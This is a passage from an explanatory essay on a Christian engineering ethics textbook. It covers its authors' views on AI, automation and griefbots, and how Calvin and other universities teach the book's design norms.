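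The argument also works against pessimists who blame machines and excuse people, but it is much weaker against those who think some technologies are dangerous whatever their makers intend. A laboratory growing a deadly virus to develop a vaccine may have only kind and honest staff, and the virus can still escape through a faulty seal. These pessimists think good motives are not enough when a small mistake can kill a great many people. They do not think the virus is evil or that technology is the root of all trouble.

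Schuurman could rightly reply that haste, greed and pride lie behind many accidents. But some accidents happen because people have limited knowledge. Chapter 6 itself distinguishes finiteness, the limits people have as creatures, from fallenness, the damage that sin does. If that distinction holds, the human heart cannot be the source of every technological danger. Chapter 3 has a better answer to this pessimist than chapter 8 does. The builder in Deuteronomy puts up a railing without assuming that anyone on the roof is wicked. By the same reasoning, an engineer might refuse to build something that no safeguard could make safe.

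Schuurman's 2019 article quotes Stephen Hawking's warning that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race" and Elon Musk's description of AI as the biggest existential threat. Schuurman acknowledged that these threats might seem far-fetched and turned to job losses as the more immediate concern. He kept to the middle path after ChatGPT's release. Gordon College's *Can AI Chatbots Reflect the Image of God?* reports that he rejected both the fear that AI will be the death of humanity and the hope that it will be its savior.

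In the 2025 article he added that no "powerful rogue machine" can derail God's plans. This claim is about how history ends, so Christians who believe it can still expect disasters before then. It gives them no reason to neglect AI safety or other ordinary precautions.

### What the authors write about AI elsewhere

The authors' direct work on AI is outside the book, and the companion website lists most of their AI talks separately from interviews about the *Field Guide*. Some of their writing on AI is older than the book. In *A Christian Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2015), VanderLeest and Schuurman start with artificial hearts and replacement hips, which make humans more like machines, and with Ray Kurzweil, the Google engineering director who hoped to download his brain into a computer. They argue that people must understand what a human being is before they can say whether a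 human-like machine is possible. They list attributes that might define a human being, without claiming to settle the matter, and turn to biblical principles under the headings of creation, fall and redemption. They end by calling for responsibility and humility.

This adds a question that most of the book's guidance on design doesn't need to address, because people don't confuse structures such as bridges with persons. Schuurman took the question further in *The Rapture of the Geeks*, an essay for In All Things in November 2015. He criticized the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a hidden human and a hidden computer and tries to tell which is which. Citing his paper with VanderLeest, he warned that defining people by what they can do risks excluding the unborn, the senile and people with certain brain injuries.

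That is a strong objection to using the test as a definition of humanity. But Alan Turing asked whether machines can think, and the objection does not show that they cannot, because a machine could have a mind of some kind without being human.

The same essay traces the hope of uploading a mind to materialism, the view that the physical world is all there is. Schuurman reasons that if the mind is only the activity of the brain, a computer could in principle simulate it, and a person could live on as software. But a materialist could deny that the person would live on, since the simulation might be a copy that goes on talking after the person has died. Schuurman objects on religious grounds that Christians expect God to raise their bodies, so living as software would be a poor substitute even if it worked.

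Automation raises the more ordinary problem of what happens to people's work. Schuurman's essay *Responsible Automation* (2016), which the Center for Faith and Work commissioned for a conference called "The Wonder and Fear of Technology", is about faith and work in an age of intelligent machines. He later cited it alongside the question of how to approach automation and possible job loss. The subject is a useful addition to chapter 9 of the *Field Guide*, which assures engineers that their own jobs can be a calling. Engineers may also be designing systems that eliminate other jobs that can be a calling, such as truck driving.

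In 2019 Schuurman cited two estimates of how many jobs automation threatened. Oxford researchers had put 47 percent of American jobs at risk from AI and computerization. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development thought only 9 percent of jobs were at high risk of disappearing completely, though many others would change significantly. Schuurman did not choose between the estimates, but he firmly rejected the idea that technology is a force beyond human control, which corrects the loose use of "inevitably" in chapter 1 of the later book.

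That article also has the most practical guidance in these writings. Schuurman adapts six questions from the media critic Neil Postman: what problem does AI solve, whose problem is it, what new problems will the solution create, who will be hurt, how will language change, and who will gain economic and political power? The last question is especially valuable. Schuurman warns that automation tends to concentrate power among fewer people, companies and nations, which a team could miss if it checks only whether its own product treats users fairly.

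In the 2025 article, Schuurman also places AI in the biblical story. He writes that flowers, traffic, music and DNA follow mathematical patterns, and that ChatGPT is possible only because of patterns in God's creation. He therefore regards AI as one of creation's good possibilities and blames its problems on the direction people give it. He hopes to find computers in the new creation, beside the trading ships that the prophet Isaiah pictures bringing treasure to Zion.

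VanderLeest argues in chapter 3 that technology is not a neutral tool that anyone can point towards good or bad ends. Saying that AI can take a good or bad direction is compatible with this if finding patterns is the good possibility and the direction comes with each product. Schuurman's example of "griefbots" illustrates this. These programs use a dead person's emails, messages and voice recordings to imitate them, so that the bereaved can go on talking to them. The makers of a griefbot design it for users to treat a simulation as a continuing relationship, so it has that direction before anyone uses it. Schuurman objects that data captures only one aspect of a person. The same objection applies to what he calls dataism, the view that everything in the world is information.

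None of this works through the nine design norms. Schuurman came close in the 2019 interview, when he said that every device has social, economic, aesthetic, justice and cultural implications, but he did not examine a particular device under each heading. He wrote in an article that year that Christian faith points to norms, and in a note he referred readers to a list in his earlier book, *Shaping a Digital World*. In 2025 he called for AI guided by wisdom, justice and stewardship, and listed good uses such as reducing traffic crashes and analyzing medical images. Justice and stewardship are two of the nine norms, but he did not say what either would require of a particular system.

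Smith wanted more of this kind of detail in the *Field Guide* itself. She noted that it briefly applies its principles to transhumanism, and wished for more case studies on how Christians should approach similar controversies. Some may appear in *Christian Wisdom for the Age of AI*, a collection Schuurman is editing, which his Calvin University page lists for July 2027. Griefbots would make a good case study. Under the clarity norm, designers would have to ensure that a grieving user understands what the program is. Under the social norm, they would have to ask whether it keeps people from turning to living friends, and under the caring norm, they would have to decide what to do for a user who cannot stop using it.

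## How has the book been used in engineering and computing courses?

Brue, Schuurman and VanderLeest planned the *Field Guide* with students in mind, and Calvin now assigns it in a course required for all its engineering majors. There is much less evidence of its use elsewhere. The design norms have spread more widely than the book, partly because engineering programs were teaching them decades before it appeared.

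### What the book offers teachers

Boxes in the text define key terms. Each chapter opens with a summary and ends with questions for reflection and discussion. Dominic Halsmer, who teaches engineering at Oral Roberts University, called the questions very thoughtful in his review for *Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith* (2023).

The most unusual teaching material is Chapter 10, in which Schuurman invents a correspondence between Daniel, a young engineer, and Professor van Wijs, who taught him at a Christian university. Daniel writes about questions that come up early in a career, and the professor advises him. The Reformed Journal reviewer thought the chapter added little new content but liked how it brought out the nuances of ethical dilemmas at work.

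Those nuances are a good reason to use letters. A teacher could write another letter in which Daniel's manager tells him to skip a test so that a product can ship on time. Under a code of ethics, he must put public safety first, but he also needs to know whom to talk to, what evidence to bring and when to refuse. Students could draft the professor's reply and compare their answers.

The companion website has a page for teachers, Calvin University's *Instructor Resources for Faith Integration in Engineering*. It describes the book as a companion text for introductory courses and capstone courses, in which final-year students bring together what they have learned. The book is meant to supply the "perspectival content", the part of a course that presents a Christian view of the subject. New teachers can read a letter of advice addressed to a younger version of the professor in chapter 10.

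The page also links to sample syllabi, but only some of those courses use the book, so the list doesn't show how many teachers have adopted it. A course can also teach the norms without assigning the book. Calvin's one-page summary of the norms is free online, and a busy teacher may find it enough.

### A required course at Calvin

The best-documented adoption is at Calvin University, where the *Field Guide* is the only textbook in the *ENGR 101 Syllabus* for Introduction to Engineering Design. Calvin taught the course in four sections in fall 2025, each with its own instructor. By the end of the course, students should be able to describe the design norms and "apply them to their design activities", use a code of ethics to work through problems they might meet in industry, and show that they can serve God through engineering.

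| Week | Lecture topics |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | What engineering is, basic mechanisms, working with others |
| 3 | Technology and values |
| 4–7 | The design process |
| 8 | A test, and an evening event where students interview an engineer |
| 9 | A student project, working with others |
| 10 | Project review, engineering ethics |
| 11 | Engineering stewardship |
| 12 | The design process |
| 13–15 | Spreadsheets, more on the design process, intellectual property |

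The syllabus links the norms to "technology and values", the topic of week 3, so students probably learn them just before they start the design process. This order is sensible because a team that thinks about justice or caring only after building something will be reluctant to start again. Stewardship is the only one of the nine norms with its own week.

It is harder to tell how much of the book students read, because the syllabus has no weekly reading list and no part of the grade is for the norms alone. The main design project, in which students make automata (mechanical figures that move), counts for 20 percent. The final exam counts for another 20 percent, as do quizzes and homework together. An instructor could test the norms in any of these, or hardly at all.

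Brue has noticed a similar problem with the book's predecessor, *Responsible Technology* (1986). In a conference abstract published by the Association of Christians in the Mathematical Sciences (ACMS) in *Parallel Session Information* (2026), he writes that many engineering programs have found its chapter on norms particularly instructive, but that less than half of the book deals directly with design. He thinks it is at least as insightful about science, politics, economics and citizenship. Courses could likewise focus on the norms in the *Field Guide* and neglect the rest. The norms appear by name in ENGR 101's objectives, but idolatry, technicism and the history of technology, which several other chapters cover, do not.

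The course also lets students use generative AI tools such as ChatGPT to brainstorm, find information and check grammar, but not to write drafts or whole sentences, or to help with calculations and homework problems. Students must check and cite whatever they take from an AI tool. Those who make unauthorized use of AI receive no credit and are reported for academic dishonesty. These rules aren't entirely consistent, since a later list of dishonest acts includes "using AI to aid report writing", which could cover the grammar checks that the course allows.

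The stated reasons for the rules are academic integrity and the learning that students lose when AI does an assignment for them. The instructors also promise conversations about when AI should be used, which would be a good opportunity to apply the norms to a product the students already know well.

### The gap in the middle years

In October 2022, six months after the book came out, Calvin's student newspaper asked students and staff about the norms. Mei's article reported broad support for them and a complaint that students hardly heard of them in the two years between ENGR 101, which introduced them, and ENGR 339, the senior design course, which returned to them. Mark Michmerhuizen, the electrical engineering professor, explained that the first and last courses treat design more abstractly.

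Isaac Timmer, then a senior, said this arrangement could make the norms feel "forced", and he attributed the gap to how technical the middle years are. Samuel Stonehouse, who had just graduated, said the norms could seem like a "checklist" to mark off when a design was finished. He wanted senior design teams to use them from the start.

These criticisms apply to Calvin's curriculum rather than the *Field Guide*, because both men would have taken ENGR 101 before the book existed. Michmerhuizen told the newspaper that the book has clear examples of good design and ethical conduct. But assigning it in the first year does not by itself change the second- and third-year curriculum.

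Monica Groenenboom, who taught two sections of ENGR 101 in 2022 and one in 2025, gave an example that would suit a technical course. Goods that travel by motorcycle over bumpy roads should arrive in as good condition as goods that travel by truck. She presented this as a matter of cultural appropriateness. Students would use that norm to decide which journey to design for, then calculate vibration and the strength of the packaging to check whether the package would survive it.

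Teachers elsewhere have tried to connect values with technical material in this way. *Holy Transistors*, a conference paper by an instructor and a senior engineering student who taught together, proposes an electronics curriculum built on biblical norms. Their department had tried morning devotions and prayers before exams, but students still saw a gap between faith and electronics. At Dordt, according to ACMS, Jonathan Gingrich and colleagues changed a transportation engineering course because such courses mostly teach highway design. They had students study how streets express a community's values and redesign streets to make them safer. The course text was Charles Marohn's *Confessions of a Recovering Engineer*, not the *Field Guide*.

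### Computing courses and other universities

The *Field Guide* is also for computer scientists, but Schuurman's course page, *CS 384 Perspectives on Computing*, lists his 2013 book *Shaping a Digital World* as the text, along with weekly readings. This final-year Calvin course covers social, ethical, legal and professional issues, including privacy, liability and what it means to be a person. His choice is probably not a criticism of the newer book, since an older Calvin handout on the norms refers engineers to the *Field Guide* and computer scientists to *Shaping a Digital World*, which applies the norms to computing in more detail.

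Dordt used *Shaping a Digital World* too. The companion website's sample syllabi include *Technology and Society* (2017), for a seminar that Nick Breems and Kevin Timmer taught mainly for seniors in engineering, computer science and philosophy. The seminar ran five years before the *Field Guide* came out, so it is not an example of the book's adoption, but it shows how much time a whole course can give to these questions. Students spent a week on the cultural mandate and the fall, another on the norms, and several on work and calling. They watched a film about Robert Oppenheimer and the atomic bomb to learn about technicism and the momentum of technical projects. Then they debated in public in teams of three and wrote papers of about 3,000 words applying the norms to topics they had chosen.

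Much of this overlaps with the *Field Guide*, which could replace parts of several of the seminar's four textbooks, but not its debates and papers, in which students had to defend a position against people who disagreed. A first-year course that also has to cover spreadsheets and woodshop training has little time for such work.

There is no confirmed current adoption at Dordt, George Fox, Baylor, Oral Roberts or LeTourneau, where one might expect it, though people at several of them work on the norms or recommend the book. Kevin Timmer and Justin Vander Werff at Dordt cite it in a 2026 paper on designing infrastructure, which extends Vander Werff's earlier work on civil engineering. According to ACMS, they consider replacing the usual cycle of building and testing prototypes with four stages: discovery, definition, development and delivery. That would help civil engineering students, who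 can't build and test a trial bridge.

Kayt Frisch and Mike Foster at George Fox say that applying the norms is difficult and time-consuming, so they have made an AI assistant to help engineers do it. They used the norms to design the assistant and then tried it on sample engineering designs. It might help a student think of people she had overlooked, but she might also rely on it instead of thinking for herself, and she needs the practice more than an experienced engineer does. ENGR 101's rules suggest a reasonable compromise, since they would let her brainstorm with the assistant but not have it write her analysis.

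Two people at Baylor have endorsed the book, but neither endorsement shows that students there have read it. William Jordan, a Baylor emeritus professor who taught engineering ethics for more than thirty years, wrote that he would use the book if he were still teaching full-time, according to Calvin University's *Book Reviews*. Dennis O'Neal, Baylor's dean of engineering and computer science, wished someone had written it when he was an undergraduate.

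### Where reviewers would put it

Halsmer suggested that Christian universities consider requiring the book in the first year of engineering. Jordan suggested using it in either a first-year introductory course or a separate ethics course. He also thought it could help Christian students and faculty at public universities, which are unlikely to offer such a course. The Reformed Journal reviewer recommended it for both beginners and graduates about to start work.

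Shatzer could imagine teachers using the book at many stages of a degree. He wrote that the early chapters introduce the field and its place in the biblical story, the middle and later chapters deal with ethics and design choices, and the letters show students what their first years in industry might be like.

His plan to spread the chapters out makes the best use of the book. First-year students have seldom had a manager or a budget, so Daniel's troubles may mean more to them three years later. The chapters nearly stand alone, so they would be easy to separate, and this would also help fill the gap in Calvin's middle years. For example, Brue's history of the electric car would fit well beside a technical course on motors or energy.

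At least three of the reviewers teach at Christian universities: Halsmer at Oral Roberts, Shatzer at Union and Frisch at George Fox. They know the students the book is for, but they also share its aims. Neither Halsmer nor Shatzer describes having taught with it. Calvin's faith and technology hub calls the book a "must-read introduction", but that recommendation is even less independent because Schuurman is developing the hub with his colleague Gayle Ermer.

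Halsmer wanted the book to say more about how engineers can answer questions about apparent conflicts between science and faith, an omission that matters for teaching. According to ACMS, Alexander Roth and Peter Staritz at Taylor University teach a similar skill with other materials. Their third-year engineering students discuss a book on evangelism and then practise conversations with an AI model, which plays characters ranging from nominal Christians to staunch atheists. Students reported feeling less anxious about discussing their faith at work.

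### Does it change how students design?

No published study appears to have measured the book's effect on students. *Holy Transistors* comes closest, since it reports quantitative and qualitative results from teaching with norms, but it evaluates changes to one electronics course rather than the *Field Guide*.

Research on students' faith suggests that the teacher may matter more than the text. Michael McGinnis of LeTourneau surveyed more than 260 engineering students and found that they grew during college in areas including their devotion to spiritual practices and their sense of calling. ACMS reports that students ranked personal relationships with professors, prayer and the discussion of faith in class highest for impact. Students may change as they grow older whatever their professors do, and we cannot tell what caused the change from a ranking of what they found helpful. Still, the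 finding is consistent with chapter 10, in which a former teacher keeps helping Daniel after graduation.

McGinnis measured students' faith, which can grow without their designs improving. Calvin is well placed to study students' designs because its students take ENGR 101 at the start and complete a design project at the end. Researchers could take senior project reports from before and after the department adopted the book, hide the dates, and have engineers judge how much the norms shaped each design. They would have to account for ChatGPT, which was released seven months after the book and may have changed student reports much more than the book did.
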